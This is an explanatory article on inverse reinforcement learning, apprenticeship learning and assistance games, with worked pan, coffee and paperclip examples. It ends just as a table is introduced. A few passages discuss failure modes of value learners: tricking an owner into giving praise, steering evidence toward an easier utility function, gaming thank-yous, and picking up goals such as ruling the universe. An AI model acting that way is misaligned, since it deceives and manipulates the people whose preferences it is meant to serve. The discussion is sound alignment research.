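# Learning a person's reward and serving it: from inverse reinforcement learning to assistance games

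## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. The goal is expressed as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, so that the agent's behaviour can be described as seeking a high total. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 1998, and roboticists used it to teach machines by demonstration. In the early 2010s, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, saw a broader use for it, in which a machine would learn human preferences by watching people and then act on those preferences. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued that watching people is an inadequate model of helping them. They proposed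 a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is.

### Decisions, policies and rewards

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

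A woman has a burnt pan after dinner. The pan can be dirty, soaking or clean. If it is dirty, she can scrub it clean at once, or leave it to soak overnight and rinse it clean in the morning. For simplicity, scrubbing always works. Each unit of effort gives her a reward of −1, and scrubbing takes two units while rinsing takes one. Leaving the pan in the sink overnight gives her a reward of −3. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

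A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Scrub whenever the pan is dirty" is a policy. The value of a policy is the average total discounted reward it earns: the reward now, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after, and so on. A single action also has a value, found by adding up what follows from it in the same way. Scrubbing is worth −2. Soaking is worth −3 for the night plus 0.9 × (−1) for the morning's rinse, or −3.9. The optimal policy for her is therefore to scrub. Reinforcement learning (RL) methods solve problems in this direction, from a known reward to a good policy.

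### Running the problem backwards

IRL infers the reward from the scrubbing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed this as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In Arora and Doshi's formal version, the learner has an MDP without its reward function and a set of trajectories, which are sequences of states and the actions the expert took in them. The learner must find the reward function that best explains those trajectories.

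One reason to infer the reward instead of copying the behaviour directly is that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does, a point Arora and Doshi credit to Russell's 1998 paper. Someone who has learned only that the woman scrubs dirty pans can't tell what she would do with a new pan that soaks clean in ten minutes, but could work it out if they knew how she weighs effort against mess. Russell also saw a scientific use for inferring rewards in modelling human and animal behaviour, where nobody can write the reward down in advance.

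Inferring a reward is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Let e be how much the woman dislikes a unit of effort and m how much she dislikes leaving a pan in the sink overnight. Scrubbing is optimal whenever 2e is no more than m + 0.9e, or equivalently whenever m is at least 1.1e. An observer who sees her scrub can infer only that m and e satisfy this inequality. The values m = 3, e = 1 fit, and so do m = 300, e = 1. So do m = 0, e = 0, since a person who cares about nothing acts optimally whatever she does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with noticing in 1998 that the problem remains ill-posed even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

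Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out their condition for a finite set of states, with the reward attached to states and the policy's choice in each state labelled a₁. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R is the list of rewards, one per state, and each P is the table of transition probabilities for an action. The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the policy, so the inequality means that departing from the policy for one step never leads to better states on average. The condition is linear in R, so a linear program can search the rewards that meet it. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards so that most states get zero. These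 are sensible tie-breakers, but the observed behaviour provides no evidence for them.

### Apprenticeship learning

The ambiguity does no harm for some purposes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a machine that could perform a task as well as the person who demonstrated it. Their example was highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and many other factors. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify a reward function for driving well.

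They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as "in the right lane" or "in collision", with unknown weights w. The value of a policy is then w · μ, where μ lists the policy's average discounted total for each feature. If the machine's feature totals lie within a small distance ε of the expert's, then the value of its policy lies within ε of the expert's for every set of weights of length at most 1, including the true ones. The machine can therefore perform nearly as well as the expert even if the true weights remain ambiguous.

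The algorithm reduces that distance step by step. It starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert outperforms it by the widest margin. An RL method then finds the best policy for those weights. The algorithm repeats these two steps, each time comparing the expert with every policy found so far, and stops when no weights give the expert an advantage of more than ε over all of them. Abbeel and Ng proved that this happens after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

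They first tested the algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid with rewards hidden in a few of its 64 blocks. It came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. Then one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) and "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). After 30 rounds they picked a policy for each style by inspection, and all five policies reproduced their styles. In the nasty style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the human and 0.133 for the learned policy. The driving test had no true reward to score against, so success was judged by how closely each policy's driving resembled the human's.

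In the fifth style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The weights that produced the matching policy include a small bonus for collisions (0.009) and penalise the right lane (−0.51) almost twice as heavily as the left (−0.28), though the style as described involves neither preference. Abbeel and Ng do not claim to have recovered the true reward, and the error does not matter if a machine only has to drive the same way.

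Arora and Doshi describe one of the successes of inverse reinforcement learning, a system that learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. In such cases the machine takes the demonstrator's place and pursues the inferred reward as its own. This suits a helicopter, but it works less well for a household robot, which should respond to a person's desire for coffee by bringing them some rather than seeking coffee for itself.

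### People who do not act optimally

So far we have assumed that the expert acts optimally or nearly so. The podcast host Daniel Filan (2020) notes that people are not optimal at achieving their goals, and that nobody knows exactly how they fall short. The learner still has to assume something about this, because no algorithm can infer a reward from behaviour without a model of how behaviour depends on reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. We call the learner's assumed model the human model, and write θ for the reward parameter, the hidden quantity that determines which reward function the person has.

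The usual choice is a noisily rational human, who takes better actions more often but not always. In a given state, the probability of an action is

P(action | θ) = exp(β × value of the action under θ) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all available actions

The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices approach optimal. Physicists call the formula the Boltzmann distribution, so the model is also commonly called "Boltzmann-rational". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace its use in IRL to two papers. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) combined it with an explicit prior over rewards, which assigns each candidate reward a probability before any observation. Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied a related model to whole trajectories, using real driving data that they describe as inherently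 noisy and imperfect.

Given a human model, IRL becomes ordinary Bayesian inference. In the pan example, suppose an observer considers two possible rewards, "tidy" and "easy-going". A pan left in the sink overnight lowers the woman's reward by 3 under "tidy", as before, and by 0 under "easy-going". Each unit of effort lowers her reward by 1 in both cases. The observer starts with even odds, sets β to 1, and sees her scrub.

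| | Tidy | Easy-going |
|---|---|---|
| Value of scrubbing | −2 | −2 |
| Value of soaking | −3.9 | −0.9 |
| Probability of scrubbing | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Observer's probability before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Observer's probability after | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The third row uses the formula. Since exp(−2) is 0.135 and exp(−3.9) is 0.020, a tidy person scrubs with probability 0.135 ÷ (0.135 + 0.020), or about 0.87. The last row uses Bayes' rule, where 0.5 × 0.87 divided by (0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.25) gives 0.78. The probability of "tidy" then rises to 0.92 if she scrubs again the next time, or falls to 0.38 if she soaks the pan instead.

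The result depends heavily on β. With β = 5, the first scrubbing alone would raise the probability of "tidy" above 0.99, and with β = 0 the observer would learn nothing from it. An observer who assumed perfect optimality could not explain why she scrubbed one evening and soaked the next, because neither candidate reward allows both. The noise lets the observer account for such inconsistencies, but it is a crude model of human error, and in general an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone what a person wants and how she errs.

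A two-option version of this formula is still in everyday use. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes the standard method for learning a reward from human choices, in which a person chooses between two clips of behaviour and the model calculates the probability of each choice from the difference between the clips' total rewards. The table shows the same calculation for pans. Developers find the reward function that best fits the choices, then train a system to optimise it. This two-stage approach is known as reward learning.

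### Acting on a belief

The observer's 0.78 and 0.22 form a belief, a probability distribution over θ that changes with each observation. If the observer is a robot that must also decide whether to wash the woman's pan, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The robot can see the pan but not her reward. A good policy for a POMDP chooses actions based on the current belief, and sometimes takes an action mainly for what it will reveal.

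In game theory, a common-payoff game has several players who each choose their own policy but all receive the same reward. They have no conflict of interest, but they may know different things and may fail to coordinate. A best response is the policy that earns one player the most reward when the other player's policy is fixed. If one housemate always leaves pans to soak, the other's best response may be to rinse them in the morning, even though a different arrangement might be better for both.

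### Observe, infer, optimise

By the mid-2010s, reinforcement learning and IRL together seemed to form a plan for AI alignment. The strongest AI systems of the time learned by reinforcement and would pursue whatever reward their designers supplied, and IRL offered a way to infer that reward from people without anyone having to write it down. An essay on Edge proposed a form of IRL as one possible route to value alignment, and argued that domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share much of the human value system in any case. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a system that would observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and try to make the world better according to those preferences, perhaps asking clarifying questions along the way.

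The most ambitious version of the plan was to run IRL on a vast record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train a powerful system on the inferred reward. People in the field knew at the time that this was naive, but they took it seriously, partly because it turned a vague worry into problems they could work on. Christiano called the general approach "a particularly promising angle on the AI safety problem", since researchers could build working systems at once and would see early if their ability to infer goals lagged behind the rest of AI. But he had reservations about its assumption that one can treat a person as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values she is imperfectly pursuing. He thought this could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

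## The view that watching is enough, and the coffee objection to it

### Taking the demonstrator's place

The plan to observe, infer and optimise works best when a machine takes over the demonstrator's controls, as it did with the helicopter and the simulated car. The machine should then adopt the demonstrator's reward unchanged. Abbeel and Ng's features recorded which lane the car was in and whether it had hit anything, and these facts about the car matter in the same way whether a person or a program is driving.

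Learning can also stop before acting starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide apprenticeship learning into a learning phase, in which the human demonstrates, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. They proved that in the deployment phase the robot does best by maximising the mean reward, which is the average of the rewards it considers possible, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is. It will get no more evidence about the reward, so it gains nothing by experimenting. Suppose the observer who put the probability of "tidy" at 0.78 now takes over the washing-up. It should assign a pan left in the sink overnight a penalty of 0.78 × 3, or 2.34. Soaking is then worth −3.24 and scrubbing −2, so it scrubs.

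Machines also have a great deal of human behaviour to watch. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, points to the record of books, films and broadcasts, which is nearly all about what people do and how others react. Even Sumerian and Egyptian accounts of copper traded for barley give some insight into people's preferences. An alien who visited Earth while everyone was on holiday could infer from vases in the middle of tables that people don't want them to fall and break. Hardly any of these people were trying to teach a machine, so their behaviour suits spectator IRL, in which the learner only watches a human who acts as if no learner were present. Russell warns that the record also contains propaganda, fiction and the ravings of lunatics, so a machine should not take it all at face value.

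### The coffee objection

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the simplest version of the plan. The first, which they call obvious and "easily fixed", is that the robot adopts the person's reward function as its own. A robot can use IRL to learn from a person's behaviour that the person wants coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee itself. The second flaw, which they thought harder to fix, is that a person who makes coffee efficiently teaches a watching robot little about how to make it.

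In a 2023 talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell gave a more general account of what goes wrong. Some goals, such as painting the wall or mitigating climate change, are common, meaning that it doesn't matter who achieves them. Other goals are indexical, a term from linguistics for words such as "I" and "here" whose reference depends on who is speaking. Drinking coffee is an indexical goal, because Russell is not happy if the robot drinks the coffee. Becoming ruler of the universe is another, and a machine that picked up that goal from an ambitious person would be a much bigger problem than one that drank coffee.

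### Three rewards that fit the same mornings

An invented example shows why more watching does not solve this. Russell's usual name for the human is Harriet. On each of thirty mornings, Harriet is alone in the kitchen except for a robot that watches her. She can make a cup of coffee and have it at breakfast, or go without. The robot considers three possible rewards, each of which pays 1 on a morning when its condition holds at breakfast and 0 otherwise:

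- Whoever is acting has coffee. Each agent applies this rule to its own choices.
- Harriet has coffee.
- Coffee exists, meaning that there is at least one cup of it in the kitchen.

All three conditions hold when Harriet makes coffee, and none holds when she doesn't. A noisily rational human with β = 1 would therefore make coffee with probability 0.73 under each of these rewards. If Harriet makes it on 22 of 30 mornings, the three rewards explain her behaviour equally well, so a robot that began by giving each a probability of one third will still do so at the end of the month, and after another thousand mornings.

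Then Harriet is ill in bed and the robot has to act.

| Robot's action | Whoever is acting has coffee | Harriet has coffee | Coffee exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cup and keep it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Make a cup and take it to Harriet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Make a cup and leave it on the counter | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best action now depends on which reward is correct. A robot that maximises the mean reward gets 2/3 whether it keeps the cup or takes it to Harriet, so it has no reason to prefer either. Any slight difference in its starting probabilities would make it prefer one.

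Better observations could rule out "coffee exists". If Harriet finds a cup her flatmate has made for himself and brews another one anyway, she evidently wants more than for coffee to exist. But no observation of Harriet can distinguish "whoever is acting has coffee" from "Harriet has coffee". Whenever Harriet is choosing, she is the person acting, so the two rewards give the same value to everything she could do in any situation. They differ only in what the robot should do when the robot is choosing. Harriet's behaviour contains no information about that, because it depends on what the robot is for, which the robot's designer has to decide.

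This ambiguity differs from the one in the pan example, where the observer could not tell how strongly the woman disliked effort and mess but could narrow down the answer by watching her make further choices in new circumstances. The observer could know everything about Harriet's preferences and still not know whether to bring her the cup.

### A fixed objective of serving

The fix that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose is to give the robot the fixed objective of optimising reward for the human. As it learns what her reward function is, it becomes better at pursuing this objective. For a robot that helps Harriet, this means choosing the policy π with the highest value of

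Σ b(θ) × V(π, θ)

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ, b is the robot's belief, and V(π, θ) is the value to Harriet of the robot following π if θ is the truth. Learning changes b. It does not change the rule that tells the robot to maximise Harriet's reward.

Under this objective, "whoever is acting has coffee" is no longer a possible goal for the robot, since V always refers to Harriet. Suppose the robot still can't tell whether she wants coffee for herself or merely wants coffee to exist, and gives each a probability of one half. Taking her the cup scores 1 in both cases, while keeping it scores 1 only if she merely wants coffee to exist, for a mean of 1/2. So the robot takes her the cup without having to find out which she wants.

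In an assistance game the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, meaning they get the same score for each outcome. If Harriet wants coffee for herself and gets it, both score 1, and if the robot keeps the coffee, both score 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish this from the similar-sounding case the objection warns against, in which a robot estimates the human's reward function and then adopts it "as its own".

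Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It came to value its queen above its knights, but it would sacrifice the queen to win a game. The queen has instrumental value for the program, while winning has final value, meaning that the program seeks it for its own sake. A robot that serves Harriet treats coffee roughly as AlphaZero treats its queen. It pursues coffee as long as she seems to want it, and stops if she turns out to want tea.

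### How far the objection reaches

The coffee objection doesn't apply to the helicopter or the car, because their rewards don't mention the demonstrator. It doesn't apply to the scientific use of IRL either, since a biologist who infers an animal's reward doesn't then act on it, or to the system Christiano described, which was meant to serve the user from the start. It applies only to machines that adopt the inferred reward literally, and a supporter of watching can accept it in full and make one small change to the design.

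It can still arise in ordinary chores, where people often bear some of the burden themselves. Suppose a woman dislikes leaving a pan in the sink by 1 unit instead of 3. She lets it soak, because soaking is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1), or −1.9, and scrubbing is worth −2. A robot that took her place and adopted her reward, counting its own effort as she counts hers, would also leave the pan overnight. But the robot's effort is no burden to her. She would lose nothing if it scrubbed the pan at once, and she would lose 1 unit if it left the pan. The robot would perform the task as well as she does and still choose the worse option for her. So whether a machine can safely adopt a reward depends on whether any part of the reward refers to the demonstrator, and designers need to check this even when the machine only takes over a job.

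Fixing the robot's objective does not require a second player either. A designer can treat Harriet's behaviour as part of the robot's environment, which leaves the robot with an ordinary POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss such a model, published by Fern and others in 2014, in which a machine helps a person whose goal it cannot observe. They say it shares their framework's idea that the robot helps the human. But the human in it does not make decisions with the robot in mind, and they need one who does to explain why a person would teach. The coffee objection is therefore a reason to change the robot's objective, but the argument for modelling the situation as a game has to come from teaching.

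### Dewey's and Bostrom's versions

The idea of a machine that pursues a goal without knowing its content is older than the 2016 paper. According to *Value learning*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should consider all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of being given a single one. A utility function scores outcomes much as a reward function does. Dewey wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning, which he thought would lead an agent to maximise specific rewards that could diverge from what people value.

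*Value learners & wireheading* describes how the agent chooses an action. The agent considers every possible future sequence of its own actions and observations. It scores each future by averaging over the possible utility functions, weighted by how probable it would find each one by then. It then multiplies each score by how likely the action makes that future, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total.

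The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Petersen quotes Bostrom's remark that the agent "retains an unchanging final goal" and that learning changes only its beliefs about that goal. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to realise the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. Its guesses about the contents may change, but its goal stays the same. Petersen adds that such an agent would have little incentive to harm people along the way, since it would think that doing so was fairly likely to violate the values in the envelope.

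The envelope setup already avoids the coffee objection, because a note saying that its writer should have coffee gives the agent no reason to pour a cup for itself. Petersen suggests replacing the envelope with a more practical target, such as what humans would find most rewarding. The agent would infer this from behaviour, including coaching and self-reports, as in IRL. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly describes assistance games as a version in which the hidden utility function is in a person's brain instead of an envelope.

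*Value learners & wireheading* describes Dewey's agent as having a "mutable value system", which seems to contradict Bostrom, but both descriptions can fit the same agent, depending on what "values" means. The weighted average of utility functions that the agent acts on changes with every observation, while the rule by which evidence determines that average stays the same. The choice of rule matters a great deal because an agent might be able to influence the evidence.

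*Superintelligence 21*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of an AI whose owner sometimes calls something it did "friendly". A reinforcement learner would try to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as a clue to something hidden that it cares about, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make the clue less useful. A reader of the post objected that the machine has no way to tell the difference, because the owner's comments are its only training data and "make the owner say it" fits them as well as the intended lesson does. The reply was that the owner's comment makes something a training example, but not an instance of what the AI is supposed to identify.

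The reply is right about an agent that already treats the word as evidence. But the objection is about how a designer would get such an agent, and here it has some force. Petersen reports a result by Everitt and Hutter, who showed that a standard agent that learns its utility function through reinforcement has an incentive to steer its evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing" and compares it to deciding that one never wanted the grapes that are out of reach.

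Russell draws the same distinction for assistance games. Reward signals provide information about how much reward a person has accumulated, but they are not the reward itself, so a robot that takes over the signal only loses information. For Harriet's robot, "reward for the human" therefore has to refer to her having what she wants. If the designer defined it as the number of times she says thank you, the robot would no longer seek coffee for itself, but it might find easier ways to be thanked than bringing her some.

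### "Putting a purpose into the machine"

In the 2016 example a robot wants coffee for itself, but in *Human Compatible* Russell describes a robot that wants Harriet to have coffee and still serves her badly. Harriet stops at a petrol station in the desert and sends her robot, Robbie, to fetch coffee. The station has none, so Robbie sets off at three miles per hour for the nearest town, two hundred miles away. He returns ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup of coffee. Harriet has been drinking iced tea and Coca-Cola in the meantime.

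Robbie's goal refers to the right person, so the coffee objection is already answered. His mistake is to treat one of Harriet's requests as a goal to achieve no matter what. Russell argues that Robbie should instead treat the order as information about her preferences. On the most cautious interpretation, he learns only that she prefers coffee to no coffee if nothing else changes. That is useful even to a robot that knows nothing else about her, but it isn't enough for him to decide whether to spend her money.

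Robbie can learn more from Harriet's order. She would not have asked for coffee if she had thought there was none nearby, or that it was absurdly expensive. So he can buy some at a reasonable price, but if it costs twenty-two dollars or is two hundred miles away, he should probably go back and tell her. She may only want something to perk her up, in which case a Coca-Cola would do just as well. This information is useful to a robot whose fixed objective is to serve Harriet, but not to one whose permanent goal is "Harriet has coffee".

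Russell often says that under the proposal the machine has no purposes of its own. Borrowing Norbert Wiener's phrase, he says that designers should avoid "putting a purpose into the machine". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that it is best not to put a specific purpose into the machine, although they earlier recommend a fixed objective. The two recommendations are compatible because the conclusion rules out only a specific purpose. In *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell says that designers should not build in a fixed, known objective, but also that the machine has to optimise something and does not know what it is. The objective is fixed, as in Bostrom's envelope example, but its content is unknown.

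Russell makes a similar point about values. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, reproduces a passage from the book in which Russell answers critics who ask whose values he will put into machines. He replies that putting in values is the mistake he wants to avoid. Machines should learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and in principle they could keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. These preferences always belong to a particular person, as "Harriet has coffee" does. But predicting what Harriet would prefer does not by itself make a machine act on her behalf. The designer still has to give it that purpose, even if it is a very general one.

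In the 2016 model, the designer writes down the machine's objective and can fix the problem in one sentence. Nobody writes down an objective of this kind for a system that learns by imitating people. Russell says in his talk that whether such systems end up aligned with human wishes by accident depends on which goals they pick up. Humans have many indexical goals, and a system that acquired those would become more dangerous as it became more capable. He concludes that "imitation learning is not alignment".

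*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* records a disagreement about whether designers know how to give an AI the right objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that they do not, writing that nobody knew how to tell an AI to maximise staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise, a very simple example of a goal that depends on an unknown fact. Russell replied that AlphaZero and similar programs are essentially old-fashioned search programs, and that people plainly know how to give such programs goals. Yudkowsky accepted this for well-defined goals in artificial environments such as board games, but maintained that designers could train a system to produce a certain webcam image without knowing how to direct it at the objects that cause the image.

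People can now tell a language model in plain English that the coffee is for Harriet, and it will understand. This answers only part of Yudkowsky's worry. Soares observes in *The Value Learning Problem* that even a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, which may differ from what its designers intended. A household robot could understand whom the coffee is for and still have been trained to produce pictures of Harriet holding a cup.

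## The view that human and robot are two players in one game

### A bad lesson in making coffee

On an ordinary morning, Harriet makes coffee in three minutes without opening the cupboard where she keeps the spare beans. A robot that watches her for a month will learn how she makes coffee when nothing goes wrong, but it won't know what to do when the jar is empty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based their case for a second player on this kind of failure. It was the harder of the two flaws they found in the plan to observe a person, infer her reward and optimise it.

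Someone who wanted the robot to take over making coffee would behave differently. In the paper's example, she would explain the steps, show the robot where the backup supplies are, and tell it what to do if the pot stays on the heating plate too long. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol and try making coffee under her guidance, even if the first results were undrinkable.

Standard IRL can't represent any of this. It assumes that a person acts as if she were alone, so it explains every action by the reward she collects for herself. If Harriet opens the cupboard, points at the beans and closes it again, a spectator robot can infer that she likes opening cupboards or that she made a mistake, but not that she did it for the robot's benefit, because the model contains no robot. For the same reason, the model leaves out the robot's questions and practice attempts.

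In a 2021 interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that IRL has a much deeper issue than the coffee objection, which is that it assumes the person does not know the robot is watching. People who know they are being watched often change what they do to be more informative. Language is an extreme case. A person can tell a helper her goals, but a robot that applied IRL to her speech would only learn how she likes to talk.

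### The eight parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore included the robot in the model. They defined the game by eight items. In their example, a human and a robot in a small office make paperclips and staples, and only the human knows how much she values each.

- **S** is the set of world states. In the office, a state records how many paperclips and staples the human owns and which round it is.
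- **Aᴴ** is the set of human actions. She can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each.
- **Aᴿ** is the set of robot actions. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.
- **T** is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions. In the office it just adds the new items to the stock.
- **Θ** is the set of possible reward parameters. In the office, θ is a number between 0 and 1. It stays the same throughout the game, and only the human observes it.
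- **R** is the reward function, which gives a number for each combination of state, human action, robot action and θ. In the office a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.
- **P₀** is a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ. The office starts with no supplies, and every θ is equally likely.
- **γ** is the discount factor. Both rounds in the office count equally, so γ is 1.

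Compared with a Markov decision process, the game adds a second set of actions and a hidden parameter with a known distribution.

The game begins with a state and a value of θ drawn at random. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see each other's actions. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, because those could reveal θ.

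Both players also know P₀. The human needs to know it because she can't predict what the robot will learn from her actions unless she knows what it believed beforehand. A conference referee who reviewed the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this strange, since the human already knows her own θ, and suggested treating P₀ as just the robot's prior belief, which works only for the robot's side of the game.

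### Why teaching pays

This definition doesn't reward teaching or learning directly. The human teaches because the robot's later work counts towards her total reward, so she can give up a little reward now and gain more later through the robot's better choices. The robot learns because it scores highest when it does what she wants. The human in the model by Fern and others has no such incentive to teach.

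The incentive also limits how much the players teach and learn. Researchers who study optimal teaching aim for efficient learning, so they look for the examples that best train a learner. In an assistance game, learning is only a means to serving the person, and information that would not change the robot's behaviour has no value. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a robot whose actions all concern chip design would mainly learn what a person wants from chips, though it could in principle learn about everything else she cares about. Its designer would not need to add a rule limiting it to that subject.

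Economists have a related model, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who has competing desires. The robot in an assistance game has no competing desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute misalignment in AI entirely to the difference in what the two parties know, since a designer who could write down the correct reward function could program it into the machine.

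### Replacing two players with one planner

A solution to the game is a pair of policies. The best pair earns the highest total reward, averaged over the possible values of θ. Finding the best policies for several cooperating players who see different things is usually extremely hard. The general problem, called a decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. General algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that each player generally has to track what the others might have seen, and therefore what they might believe.

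An assistance game is much simpler because both players see the state and all the actions, and only θ is private. If the human knows how the robot interprets her behaviour, she can work out exactly what it believes, and the robot only has to keep track of θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players see. The coordinator does not know θ, so it can't tell the human which action to take. Instead it gives her a decision rule, which lists an action for each possible θ, and gives the robot an ordinary action. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a human and a robot preparing either a sandwich or tomato soup, where only the human knows which. The coordinator might tell the human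 to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and tell the robot to prepare bread in either case. When the human prepares tomatoes, the robot learns that she wants soup.

Each hidden state of this POMDP combines a world state with a value of θ, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the coordinator can match any pair of policies the two players might follow. After any history, it can tell the robot to take the action the robot's policy prescribes, and give the human a rule that assigns to each θ the action the human's policy prescribes for that θ. The players can also match any policy the coordinator might follow, since each can calculate the coordinator's plan and carry out their own half of it.

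A referee objected to this last step because the coordinator's actions include rules for the human, and the robot does not know θ. But the robot can calculate the whole rule without knowing which part of it applies, and it has to, because it uses the rule to interpret each human action.

The reduction also shows that the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ. An optimal policy for a POMDP depends only on the current belief about the hidden state, which here means the visible world state and the probabilities of the different values of θ. So the game has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief, while the human's depends on those two things and θ. If two different weeks of washing-up both leave the robot with a probability of 0.78 that the woman is tidy, and the same pan is in the sink, it can act the same way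 after either.

The reduced problem can still be very hard because the coordinator has many more actions, even though the number of hidden states stays small. If the cook has four options at each step and there are two recipes, the cook has 4², or 16, possible decision rules. Combining each rule with the robot's own four options gives the coordinator 64 choices. With six recipes it would have 16,384. Malik and colleagues later found a way to avoid this growth. In 2016 the reduction mainly showed that assistance games are much easier than the general case, and it justified approximate methods that track only the robot's belief.

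### Where inverse reinforcement learning fits in

The office example is an apprenticeship game with one action in each phase, first the human's and then the robot's. On its turn, the robot therefore does best by maximising the mean reward. If m is the robot's mean estimate of θ, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and 50 of each are worth 50. So the robot should make only staples if m is below 4/9, only paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

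Suppose the human gives an expert demonstration, meaning that she maximises the reward from her own turn and ignores what her action teaches the robot. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. If θ is exactly 0.5, she has no reason to prefer either, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she makes one of each. The robot's best response is IRL, which here means inferring θ from her action, assuming she is an expert, and then maximising the mean reward. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. In the same way, IRL with a noisily rational model of the human is a best response to a noisy expert.

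So IRL is the right policy for a robot whose human really does behave as if it were not there. But if the human knows that the robot will respond in this way, her own best response is no longer to behave like that. Her choice now determines the output of both rounds:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
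| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

One of each is best when neither 92(1 − θ) nor 92θ is greater than 51, which means θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. Within that range she gives a pedagogic demonstration, choosing her action partly for what the robot will learn from it.

Russell (2019) works through one such case in dollars in *Provably Beneficial AI*. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth $1.02, while a paperclip and a staple are worth $1.00. An expert makes two staples and the robot follows with 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she instead makes one of each, she loses two cents on her own turn, but the total rises to $51.00.

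The example proves the paper's central theorem. Although IRL is the best response to expert demonstration, in some apprenticeship games expert demonstration is not the human's best response to an IRL robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the expert assumption on purpose. They add that wrong assumptions about user behavior are a notorious source of software bugs.

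### How much teaching is worth

The theorem shows that teaching can help, but not by how much. The average totals below are calculated from the rules of the office game, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and do not appear in the paper.

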